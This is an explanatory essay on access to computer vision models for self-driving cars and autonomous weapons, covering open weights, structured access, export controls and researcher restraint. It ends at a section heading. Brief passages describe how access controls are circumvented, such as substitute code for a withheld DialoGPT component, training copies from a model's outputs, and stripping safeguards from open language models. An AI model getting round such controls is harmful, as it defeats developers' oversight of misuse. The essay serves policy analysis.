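# Who should have access to the computer vision models behind self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

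## How computer vision models reach cars and weapons

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. A vision model is a trained program that identifies what is in an image or video, where it is and how it moves. Phones use vision models to sort photographs and hospitals use them to read scans. Driverless cars use them to find pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, and some weapons use them to find targets.

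Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons use the same kinds of computer vision model, so governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should be able to obtain one and who should decide. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly someone receives when they get "access".

### What a vision model does

Four tasks cover most of what cars and weapons need from computer vision. Detection draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class, such as "cyclist". Segmentation assigns each pixel to a class, such as road, pavement or sky. Tracking links detections from one frame to the next to estimate each object's path and speed. Depth estimation predicts how far away each object is.

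A single camera does not measure distance directly, but a model can infer it. In their review *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles*, Sali, Meribout and colleagues (2025) describe how a second network estimates an object's position in three dimensions from its class and the shape and size of its box. A lorry with a tiny box, for example, is probably far away. The estimate is less accurate than a reading from a laser scanner (lidar), but Sali and colleagues think it is good enough for a car to act on.

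Engineers used to write image-processing rules by hand, with one program for vehicles and another for pedestrians. Developers now train a model instead. They run labelled examples through it, and software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Detectors can miss objects that are there or report objects that are not. Sali and colleagues argue that a car should above all avoid misses, since overlooking a pedestrian is worse than braking needlessly. In a weapon, a false report can get someone killed, so the same detector may need quite different tuning in the two settings.

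### Inside a car

Perception is the part of a car or weapon system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, other software then predicts what everyone else on the road will do, plans a path and operates the steering and brakes.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system that drives the company's robotaxis. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their meanings and learned numerical summaries. A slower vision-language model, which processes both text and images, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a technically clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts how other road users will move and generates a trajectory for the car. A separate layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in similar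 terms, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Perception is becoming harder to separate from the rest of a self-driving system, which makes access to it harder to control. Early driverless cars had separate modules for pedestrians, tracking cars and traffic lights, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models, and elsewhere the field is heading towards "end-to-end" models that map sensor data straight to driving actions. A laboratory can withhold a pedestrian detector that is a separate file, or a government can put it on a control list, but in a pure end-to-end model perception is part of one large network. Waymo has not adopted that design, partly because its checking layer needs explicit objects to check against.

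### Inside a weapon

In a weapon that recognises targets, as in a car, perception sits between the sensor and whatever acts on the result. Weapons differ in how they use that result. Some show it on a screen, and a person decides what to do. Others use it to follow a target that a person has already chosen. Others also choose the target, and only these are autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

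Diplomats have spent years trying to define lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and a United Nations group of government experts (GGE) has been drafting possible rules on them. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a system still counts if its users specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within the class to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation in the group's July 2026 draft "workable and principled". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a later United Nations transcript.

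Delegations had argued at length over the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. An earlier definition, quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), has only "select and engage". Vision models do the identifying. But a drone that only follows a target its operator chose also carries a vision model and falls outside the definition, so a rule about autonomous weapons would cover different things from a rule about vision models.

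### What there is to share

"Access to the model" can mean half a dozen things. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, separate the part of the model on offer, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. They had general-purpose AI in mind, but the scheme suits vision models well. The parts, roughly in the order in which a developer produces them, are these:

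- The published method is a paper that explains the model's design and training. It lets a skilled team build its own version, provided the team has data, computing power and time.
- Code saves that team months of engineering. Before training, though, it detects nothing.
- General weights come from training on everyday images, and they work at once. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, took ready-made detectors from the YOLO11 family, which had learned from a public collection of ordinary photographs, and used them for emergency braking in a driving simulator.
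- Labelled data lets its holder train or improve any model. The review by Sali and colleagues gives a neat illustration: one detector design scored 67.0 per cent on a standard accuracy measure after training on a single public dataset, 70.4 per cent with a second dataset added and 75.9 per cent with a third. The design stayed the same throughout.
- Fine-tuned weights come from further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Their holder gets much of the benefit of that data without ever seeing it.
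- The finished product is the car or the weapon. The buyer gets the capability, tied to particular hardware, and perhaps no means of examining or changing the model inside.

Object detectors can be small files. Those that Sali and colleagues compare include one of 4 megabytes and one of 330, so a memory stick could hold many of them. Some of their comparisons use photographs of vehicles taken from drones, with the same families of detector that researchers test for use in cars.

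Withholding one part of a model achieves little if people can get the rest. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its output. Determined users found substitute code online. Access to one part can also expose another, since someone who can only query a model may collect its outputs and train a copy on them.

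In the car industry, public access divides roughly between academic and commercial work. Papers, code and general detectors are public in large numbers. Companies keep their fine-tuned weights and driving data private, and Sali and colleagues complain that competition has led them to withhold algorithms, firmware and sometimes even hardware details. In their review, Sali and colleagues can say only that Tesla "likely" uses a YOLO-type detector.

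### Forms of access, and who wants them

Publishing a method makes it permanently available to everyone, as does releasing a model's weights for download. A licence may forbid military use, but the model will still run for military users, and Kembery and colleagues stress that nobody can retract a model once it has spread. A paid licence gives access to fewer people. The developer knows who the customer is and can go to court if the customer breaks the terms, though the customer may still have a copy.

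A customer using a remote service never holds a copy of the model. Images go to the developer's servers and answers come back, and the developer can end the arrangement at any time. A sealed copy inside a product falls between a download and a service, because the buyer physically has the model but it sits behind whatever locks the manufacturer has fitted. Inspection lets an outsider examine a model without keeping it. Shevlane suggests one version in which a researcher sends the developer an analysis tool, and the developer runs it and returns the results. Employment also gives access, since an engineer on the team may work with the code, data and weights every day, and keeps the know-how after leaving.

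Different groups need different forms of access. Academic researchers would like weights and data from commercial systems. Sali and colleagues point out that without them, researchers rely on existing datasets that cover limited situations, and their work may never reach a product. A carmaker mostly wants a system that works and a supplier who answers for it when it doesn't, so licences and sealed units suit it well. Armed forces have reason to want weights that they can fine-tune themselves and run without a supplier's permission. They also fund research that looks entirely civilian. For example, a US Army laboratory helped fund the emergency-braking study by Sharma and colleagues.

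Foreign firms want the same things as domestic firms, but a government may worry about who backs them. An armed group is unlikely to get a licence, so it depends on free downloads and products on open sale. Regulators and legislators need answers from companies more than they need copies of the models. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven American driverless-vehicle operators 14 questions, including how often humans intervene and how long the connection to remote staff takes, according to a report from his office. Members of the public have an interest in all of this as passengers, pedestrians and people who may live near a war, but they mostly get only the finished products.

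### Structured access and the missing network

Offering a model as a remote service seems to be a way to share its benefits while keeping control of it. Shevlane calls the general idea structured access, meaning a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent the user from using the system harmfully or getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

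The definition covers two kinds of controls, and the scheme needs both. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are in the software, such as when the developer leaves out a capability in training, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or building a version without them. Shevlane gives a computer vision example, Google's Cloud Vision service, which offers facial recognition only for a particular set of celebrities and only to customers Google approves.

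His underlying argument is about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. He says practical knowledge of it has "no sweet spot", because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. Structured access avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without giving them the information behind it. This is feasible when the tool runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can monitor requests, limit their number, change the rules and cut people off.

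Relying on a network connection is much worse for a car on a motorway. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 6 metres, more than its own length, during a network delay of 0.2 seconds, before the brakes begin to slow it.

Delays of that size do occur. For *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues fitted a Kia for remote driving over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. They measured an average of 202 milliseconds between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the remote driver's screen, and judged the set-up safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. Much of that delay comes from handling video for a human viewer; a command and its reply together took only 47 milliseconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American assistance centres and 250 to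 those abroad. Waymo's remote staff do not steer the cars but offer advice, which the car's own system may reject.

Six metres is the price of a slow link, though, and a fast one can beat the computer in the car. Sharma and colleagues write the stopping distance as

$$s = v\,(t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{model}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration, and the two times are the network's round trip and the model's own processing. The braking term on the right is the same wherever the model runs, so the contest is over the first term. Their on-board detector needed 95 milliseconds per image. A remote graphics processor ran a larger, more accurate detector in 29 milliseconds, and the median network round trip added 22. At 30 metres a second, that makes 2.9 metres of travel for the on-board model against 1.5 for the remote one. In the simulations the remote detector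 also picked up obstacles almost 20 metres sooner.

This is a real objection to the claim that driving models must run in the car because networks are slow. The test conditions were favorable, with a single camera, small images, a stationary obstacle and artificial delays instead of a live cloud service. Even so, when the researchers raised the network delay to between 55 and 65 milliseconds, the advantage largely disappeared and a fast truck braked too late. With the rarest and longest delays, trucks failed at 40 miles an hour.

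Network capacity is a further obstacle to running the models in the cloud. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) modelled New York City and found that 5G could carry raw sensor data from driverless cars only if they made up no more than about 2 per cent of the city's registered vehicles, assuming that 45 per cent of them were in use at once. The limit rose to about 9 per cent if each car processed its images first and sent a compressed summary. This second arrangement matters for access because the vision part of the model stays in the car, while the planning moves to the data centre.

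Parsa and colleagues also want regulators to require a fallback in the vehicle in case the connection drops. Shevlane himself had pointed out that a driverless car cannot count on always having a strong connection, and that a system that works only most of the time is no use for braking.

A drone under radio jamming is the extreme case because it has no link at all. Reducing the average delay would not help, and the drone can recognise objects only if the model is on board.

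Both machines therefore need an on-device model, one that runs on their own computer without a network link. This usually means the developer has to hand over a copy of the model. Shevlane lists ways to protect that copy: scrambling the model's structure, making it fail if anyone alters the weights, encrypting it with a key held on secure hardware, and placing it in parts of a vehicle that the owner cannot easily reach. He still calls structured access on other people's machines "an uphill struggle", and the developer can no longer watch what users do.

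Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big for a car and uses them to train smaller "student" models, which run on the small computers in its vehicles. The teacher models and the driving data can remain on the company's servers, so structured access could work well for those.

### Five positions on access

People who accept all of these technical facts still draw different conclusions from them. Their proposals fall into five broad positions:

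1. Vision models should stay open, with methods, code and general weights free for anyone to use.
2. Researchers and developers should restrain themselves, by holding back some work and refusing some customers.
3. Governments should control exports, so that sending certain models, data or technical knowledge abroad requires a licence.
4. Countries should keep rivals' driving systems off their own roads.
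5. The law should leave models alone and regulate the finished vehicle or weapon.

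## The case for leaving vision models open

Computer vision is already fairly open, so people who want it to stay open are mostly defending current practice. Few of them ask companies to publish everything they have. The State of AI reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, spoke in favor of open models in July 2026 but added that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

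Huang was sharing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It launched with 25 signatories, according to Fortune (2026). The list later grew to more than 250 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Uber and the military software supplier Palantir. The letter is about AI in general, so it is necessary to check whether its arguments apply to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

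### Research, competition and access

One argument for publishing a model's weights is that it avoids waste. From the New World's *The Case For Open Source* points out that training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can adapt the model to many purposes without paying to train it again, and talented engineers without rich employers can take part.

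Vision researchers already build on models and data that others have released. Sharma and colleagues used downloaded detectors in their emergency-braking study, and NVIDIA tests its driving models on LingoQA, Wayve's published set of questions about road scenes. Openness makes research cheaper for outsiders, but it is less clear that it produces better cars. Waymo built its robotaxis while keeping its driving models private, though its engineers could read everyone else's papers.

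The letter's signatories also argue that open weights stop a few companies from dominating AI. Many firms can build on the same model, so they compete on price and quality, and a customer can change supplier without losing what it has built. In driving, a small lorry maker that could never collect 100,000 hours of road video could start from someone else's model. The signatories have their own interests, because a company that sells chips or cloud computing gains when models are free. They may still be right, but this suggests that market power could move from models to chips instead of disappearing.

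The letter is mostly about American businesses and public institutions, but Huang claimed more broadly in his post that AI will "be built by every country" and that open models "enable sovereignty". The argument for open models in poorer countries applies well to vision models. A detector of a few megabytes can run on cheap hardware, and a university can fine-tune it on photographs of local roads, including vehicles that a Californian company has little commercial reason to learn about.

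A remote service is a less secure basis for any of this than a copy already on a university's own computer, because the supplier can withdraw the service and nobody can switch off the copy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

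Another argument for open models is that outsiders can check them. Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", the letter's signatories write, whereas open weights let many people look for faults and repair them, as programmers do with open-source software. For example, a researcher who has the weights of a pedestrian detector can run it on thousands of pictures of children, wheelchair users or badly lit streets and count the misses, without asking the developer. There is a separate dispute about whether such checking makes cars and weapons safer in use.

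### The comparison with engines, radios and chips

People accept many dual-use technologies. According to From the New World, the transmitter in a phone differs little from one in a remote-controlled bomb. Armies also need cars, ships and microchips as much as civilians do. Banning civilian cars because armies drive them would be an economic disaster. On this view, restricting dual-use models would be the same kind of mistake, and it would also weaken the country's own forces, which have drawn on open civilian research for centuries.

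This is a good argument against banning civilian use, but hardly anyone wants such a ban. Governments leave ordinary engines, radios and chips on open sale but require licences to export some of the powerful or specialised ones. The comparison supports free access to everyday detectors but doesn't settle what to do about a model fine-tuned on military images. Nitroglycerine, another of the essay's examples, arguably supports restricting access, because heart patients get it in tiny doses from a pharmacist and the law treats the explosive very differently.

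The comparison with engines is also weak because someone who downloads a model can make a million copies for almost nothing, while someone who buys an engine has only one. Easy copying also makes it inexpensive to spread the benefits.

### Open models on the road

One example of openness in driving is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, so it is not an automated driving system. Most of the software carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Drivers typically run it on a device that comma.ai sells. *comma.ai openpilot*, a technical account of the March 2026 version, reports more than 20,000 users, 325 car models and 300 million miles. Unless users turn data collection off, their cars send road video to comma.ai, which trains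 later versions on it.

The other is Alpamayo, a family of models that take video from several cameras and produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds, along with a written explanation of the choice. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights. NVIDIA (2026) offers the parts on very different terms:

| Part | What it contains | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three models, with 10 to 34 billion weights | Free for commercial use, alteration and redistribution, after users log in and accept the terms |
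| Code | Training recipes, a driving simulator and labelling tools | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Public driving data | 1,700 hours from 25 countries | Twelve months' use, only for developing vehicles with NVIDIA technology; no redistribution |
| Training data | About 115,000 hours for the largest model | Private |

NVIDIA first released the models for research and development, then extended the commercial licence to the whole family in August 2026. Its announcement gives much the same reasons as the open letter: companies keep control of their own data and don't have to train every basic capability from scratch. The data licence forbids surveillance and law-enforcement use. NVIDIA's summary of the weights licence mentions no such limits, so under that licence an arms manufacturer gets the same terms as a carmaker.

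Alpamayo is a teacher model, like those that Waymo keeps on its own servers, so structured access would have worked, but NVIDIA chose openness. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason, because the student models are supposed to run on its in-car chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*.

People had downloaded NVIDIA's Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, the company's head of autonomous vehicle research, warns against treating downloads as proof that the models are in production cars. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with the models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It says the carmakers Lucid and JLR, Uber, and a research group at Berkeley are interested in them.

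These releases support some arguments for openness better than others. Researchers get a great deal from Alpamayo, including public contests on a shared simulator. Poorer countries get less, because the largest model used most of the 80 gigabytes of memory on the data-centre processor NVIDIA tested it on. Rivals get a free model, but it isn't the best at everything. On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unfamiliar road scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. Outsiders can examine the teacher model, but a carmaker may keep private the smaller model that drives the car.

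### A state under attack

Supporters of openness can also argue that open weights help countries defend themselves. A country facing invasion may have good programmers and plenty of cheap drones but no laboratory that could train a vision model from scratch. Open weights give it a model to build on immediately, without a foreign supplier's permission. Ukraine, for example, has put vision models on its drones. The open letter's signatories make a similar argument about cybersecurity, saying that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

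An invader can download an open model too, and if both armies gain equally, the release does nothing for the defence. But there is reason to think the weaker side gains more. A rich attacker could have trained its own detector anyway, so a free one only saves it money, while the defender gets something it would otherwise lack.

Whether an open model helps the attacker or the defender more depends on who they are. When an armed group attacks a state that has its own engineers, the free model helps the attacker more. But the side with more drones, chips and labelled footage, often the larger army, will get more out of the same weights.

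An ally could also give the defender the weights privately, without helping everyone else. The defender would then depend on the ally's goodwill, and the weights might leak, but the attacker wouldn't automatically get a copy. The argument is therefore a good reason to get vision models to threatened states, but a much weaker reason to publish them. The case for publishing is strongest when the threatened state has no such ally.

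### Release cannot be undone

The main objection to open weights is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The letter's signatories accept this premise, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. A website can take a file down, but anyone who already has it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its language models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls, so there was no central copy to remove.

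Much of the worry about open language models concerns their safeguards, which users can often remove easily, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. An ordinary detector never refuses a request, so it has no such safeguards to remove. But the developer also has no protection to build in before release, so any limit on use has to come from the licence or the law.

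Defenders of open models usually reply that critics should count only the added risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), comparing the risks of open weights with those of existing technology, including closed models. By this test, releasing one more general street-scene detector adds very little risk, because people who want to misuse one can already download many others. The logic of the comparison is sound, though evidence is needed to show how much restrictions would actually keep from anyone.

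The test works much less well for a model that is the first of its kind. Weights fine-tuned on rare military footage carry the benefit of data that almost nobody else has, so publishing them could add a lot of risk. Applying the test repeatedly is also a problem, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when people judge the next. Many small additions could then add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

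### What American policy says

The NTIA report responded to an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which asked for a study of powerful models with public weights. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence was not good enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government let developers keep publishing while it collected evidence, measured how far open models trail closed ones, and prepared to restrict access if the risks grew.

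A difficulty with waiting, according to NTIA, is that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers have built or released models capable of causing it. Monitoring would then help with the next model but not with the one already in circulation.

The report hardly applies to most vision models, though supporters of openness sometimes treat it as a general endorsement. The agency's definition covered models with at least "tens of billions" of weights that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Even at one byte per weight, the 330-megabyte detector that Sali and colleagues reviewed has only about 330 million weights, a small fraction of the threshold. Alpamayo 2 Super is big enough, but to be covered it would also have to be capable of tasks that pose such a risk.

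Federal policy has since moved further towards openness. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging open-weight AI, and FedScoop (2025) quotes its claim that open models have "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards. In August 2026 the Trump administration showed companies a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. The scheme covers only closed models and expressly leaves released open models alone, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same time that they were considering adding open models.

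Politicians now worry more about whose open models Americans use. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and urged the country to build its own alternative. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the Chinese models had not been banned as of October. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, partly because they lower the cost of AI.

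## The case for restraint by researchers and developers

Developers cannot take back a model once they have published it, so their last good chance to prevent its misuse comes before release. Supporters of restraint conclude that researchers and companies share responsibility for what others do with their vision models. They want developers to think about likely uses before publishing, hold back some work and turn away some customers, whether or not the law requires it.

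### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

The best-known example is Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detector as a graduate student at the University of Washington. Its main attraction was speed. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported in *YOLOv3* that the third version could process a small image in 22 milliseconds, three times as fast as a rival of similar accuracy. That is fast enough for live video, which makes the detector useful in both cars and drones.

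Most of the YOLOv3 report, which links to the model's code, is a jokey account of engineering choices, but it ends by asking what people are going to do with these detectors "now that we have them". Redmon and Farhadi note that many vision researchers work at Google and Facebook and that the other big funder is the military, whose record of killing people with new technology they mention sarcastically. A footnote discloses that the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded the work. Redmon and Farhadi hope that most people use computer vision for harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park, but they write that researchers must at least "consider the harm our work might be doing" and look for ways to reduce it.

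Less than two years later, Redmon gave up vision research. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he announced this during a Twitter argument about NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had begun asking authors to describe the wider effects of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of research that someone should decide not to submit because of those effects. Redmon offered his own, saying he had enjoyed the work but its military applications and the threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore".

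Grosse thought predicting social effects was difficult and best left to specialists. Redmon replied that difficulty was a bad excuse for not thinking about them. Grosse had a point, since the designer of a general detector cannot foresee every use of it. But Redmon could see without a specialist's help that armed forces might be interested, because a naval research office was helping to pay for the work. Others said Redmon should have stayed in the field and used his reputation to warn people, or worked only on medical images.

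Redmon also argued that facial recognition would not exist if enough researchers thought about its risks. This depends on how many researchers act, because one person's departure changes little. Other developers continued the YOLO series, whose later versions include the YOLO11 detectors that Sharma and colleagues used for emergency braking. Someone can still have a good reason to leave, just as a worker may refuse a job in an arms factory knowing that it will hire somebody else. This supports Redmon's decision as a matter of conscience, but it doesn't show that such decisions make anyone safer.

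Redmon has since returned to the field. He is a core author of *OlmoEarth* by Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025), which presents a family of models for satellite images. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that Farhadi now runs, and their users map crops in Kenya and monitor mangrove forests. In an interview for The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, Redmon praised open release because partner organisations can fine-tune the models and would keep them if Ai2 disappeared.

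Joseph Redmon put the original YOLO code in the public domain, with no conditions. OlmoEarth, an environmental project, also lets people download its model weights, but its licence bars military use and use by extractive industries, according to Guerrero, who works for the software company Voxel51. Restricting use in this way is a milder kind of restraint than leaving the field.

### The protest over Project Maven

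Unlike Redmon, who acted alone, staff at Google protested together against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects automatically in drone footage. Google supplied some of the AI. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) recounts how leaked emails from 2018 showed that the company had tried to hide its part. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

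Google's employees had more influence than a researcher whose code is already public, because Google needed their labour and could stop supplying the Pentagon when the contract ended. However, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons. A company's managers can withdraw a voluntary promise when they no longer want to keep it, so people who rely on such promises need something that makes them harder to withdraw, such as a contract or a law.

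### How closely the field is tied to armies and police

To test whether Maven has anything to do with researchers who never work on a weapon, Garcia and Katirai collected sponsor lists from 36 editions of the three leading computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. After merging duplicates and removing universities, publishers and other organisations that do not develop the technology, they had 469 companies and research institutes.

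The researchers read each sponsor's official website, searched the web for evidence of military or surveillance work, and then checked six public databases of companies in those businesses. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29 per cent) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15 per cent), or 44 per cent in all. They counted sponsors with both kinds of tie as military. About 30 per cent of the companies with ties did not advertise them.

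Sponsorship is decent evidence of who is interested in the field. Sponsors recruit and show their products at the conferences, and Garcia and Katirai argue that this puts them in a good position to influence research. But their data describe companies, and cannot be used to trace a particular model from a paper to a weapon. A large technology firm with one defence contract counts the same towards the 44 per cent as a missile manufacturer. Garcia and Katirai describe their finding as a correlation, and warn that they relied mainly on sources in English. This may partly explain why they found military ties for 38 per cent of American sponsors and only 9 per cent of Chinese ones.

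One example cited by advocates of restraint shows that a funder's identity is not enough to tell how research will be used. NATO paid for research on finding buried landmines with computer vision, including a project that used drones to watch trained honeybees gather around traces of explosive. Mines kill and injure thousands of people a year, most of them civilians, so this is humanitarian work with a military sponsor. But an army could also use the technique to clear a path for an attack.

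*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. It counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its text contained at least one word from a list of indicators. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from half for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for papers from the 2010s. Because patents also cited more papers overall, the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

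The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). Kalluri and colleagues point out that the documents themselves describe these uses, so researchers cannot blame them all on criminals who misused innocent work. They also noticed that authors often use the word "objects" to refer to people as well as things.

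These figures are weaker evidence about cars and weapons than they might seem. A driverless car must extract data about people to avoid hitting them, so a pedestrian detector counts towards the 90 per cent, as does a system for following protesters. A patent may mention surveillance as one possible use in a long list, and may cite a paper only as background. Many patents never become products. Kalluri and colleagues did not measure weapons, and a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to publish its methods in a patent.

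CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its study of surveillance research that people often use such algorithms for harmless commercial purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. CSET also notes in the full report that publication counts leave out classified work and unpublished industry work.

Together the two studies make it hard for vision researchers to say that military and police use of their work is a rare accident. They don't show that withholding a particular paper would have prevented any harm. Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the patent study, nevertheless suggests in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that vision researchers could exercise a right of conscientious objection, protest together, cancel surveillance projects or switch to studying the field's ethics.

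### Ways to release less

Quitting and publishing everything are extremes, and most proposals for restraint fall between them. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, describe openness as a continuum. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist and Vincent Boulanin works at a peace research institute in Stockholm. They wrote about robots in general, and they think that closing research indiscriminately would be "very damaging". Several of their options would work for vision models, some better than others:

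- A developer can edit the publication, leaving out the details that would help a malicious user most. This suits a paper better than a set of weights, which works whether or not anyone explains it.
- Staged release means publishing a weak or partial version first and watching for misuse before publishing more. OpenAI did this with its language models from GPT-2 onwards. Watching is hard once users have their own copies of a detector.
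- Vetted access limits the model to identified people or organisations that accept terms of use. Structured access through a remote service is one way to do this, but a developer can also hand copies to a few trusted users.
- A version with reduced functions might omit certain classes of object. The protection is modest when recipients have the weights, since fine-tuning can teach a model new classes.
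- Technical safeguards include geofencing, which stops a machine from working in certain places, and protection against tampering. They fit a finished drone or car better than a bare model.
- A licence or code of conduct permits some uses and forbids others. Boston Dynamics, for example, prohibits its customers from putting weapons on its general-purpose robots.

Choosing among these requires some idea of the risk. Righetti and Boulanin suggest starting with three questions: what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The first is often easy, since the general ways to misuse such technology, such as military operations, terrorism, crime and surveillance, are well known. Likelihood depends on how mature the work is, how easily people can get it and how much skill they need to use it. For severity, a developer considers who would suffer, over how wide an area and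 for how long, and whether the harm would come directly from the misuse or only after further steps. Their example of a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two:

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
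| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

Righetti and Boulanin do not score a vision model, but doing so is easy. Suppose a university wants to publish the weights of a good street-scene detector, with clear instructions. Anyone could download the model and use it at once, so the likelihood that someone will misuse it is high (3). The detector could help a weapon injure people but cannot injure anyone by itself, so medium severity (2) seems reasonable. Multiplying the two gives a score of 6.

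The matrix is unclear about some scores, including 6. That score is high on the grid, but in the accompanying key it falls in both the medium band, where a developer should reduce the risk, and the high band, where the developer should reduce it drastically or not publish. The university might instead count only the harm that one more detector would add when others are already available, as NTIA did in its report on open weights. Severity would then fall to 1 and the score to 3, which is medium on the grid and low in the key.

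Giving the same detector only to vetted researchers might cut the likelihood to 1, for a score of 2, which is low by any interpretation. Weights fine-tuned on rare military footage could reach 9 if the developer put them on a public website. The matrix separates easy cases like these, but scores in between depend on what counts as harm and on whether the person scoring the release wants to publish it. Righetti and Boulanin accept that such judgements are partly subjective. They recommend involving people with different interests, including those whom misuse might hurt, and weighing the result against the benefits of openness.

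A researcher in a hurry to publish has little reason to do any of this voluntarily, so Righetti and Boulanin want funders to ask for risk assessments and conferences to reward them. They also suggest that the robotics community could screen risky papers before publication, as two preprint servers in biology and medicine already do, and ask people who download risky code to identify themselves and state their purpose. Companies that make synthetic genes commonly ask their customers for the same information. Righetti and Boulanin add that the rules must stop companies and governments from using safety as an excuse to close off research.

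A gene synthesis company makes a physical product for each order, so it can check each customer. When a model is downloaded, the first vetted user who breaks the rules can pass the file to everyone else. Vetting is therefore most useful when a model has few recipients.

### Licences that restrict use

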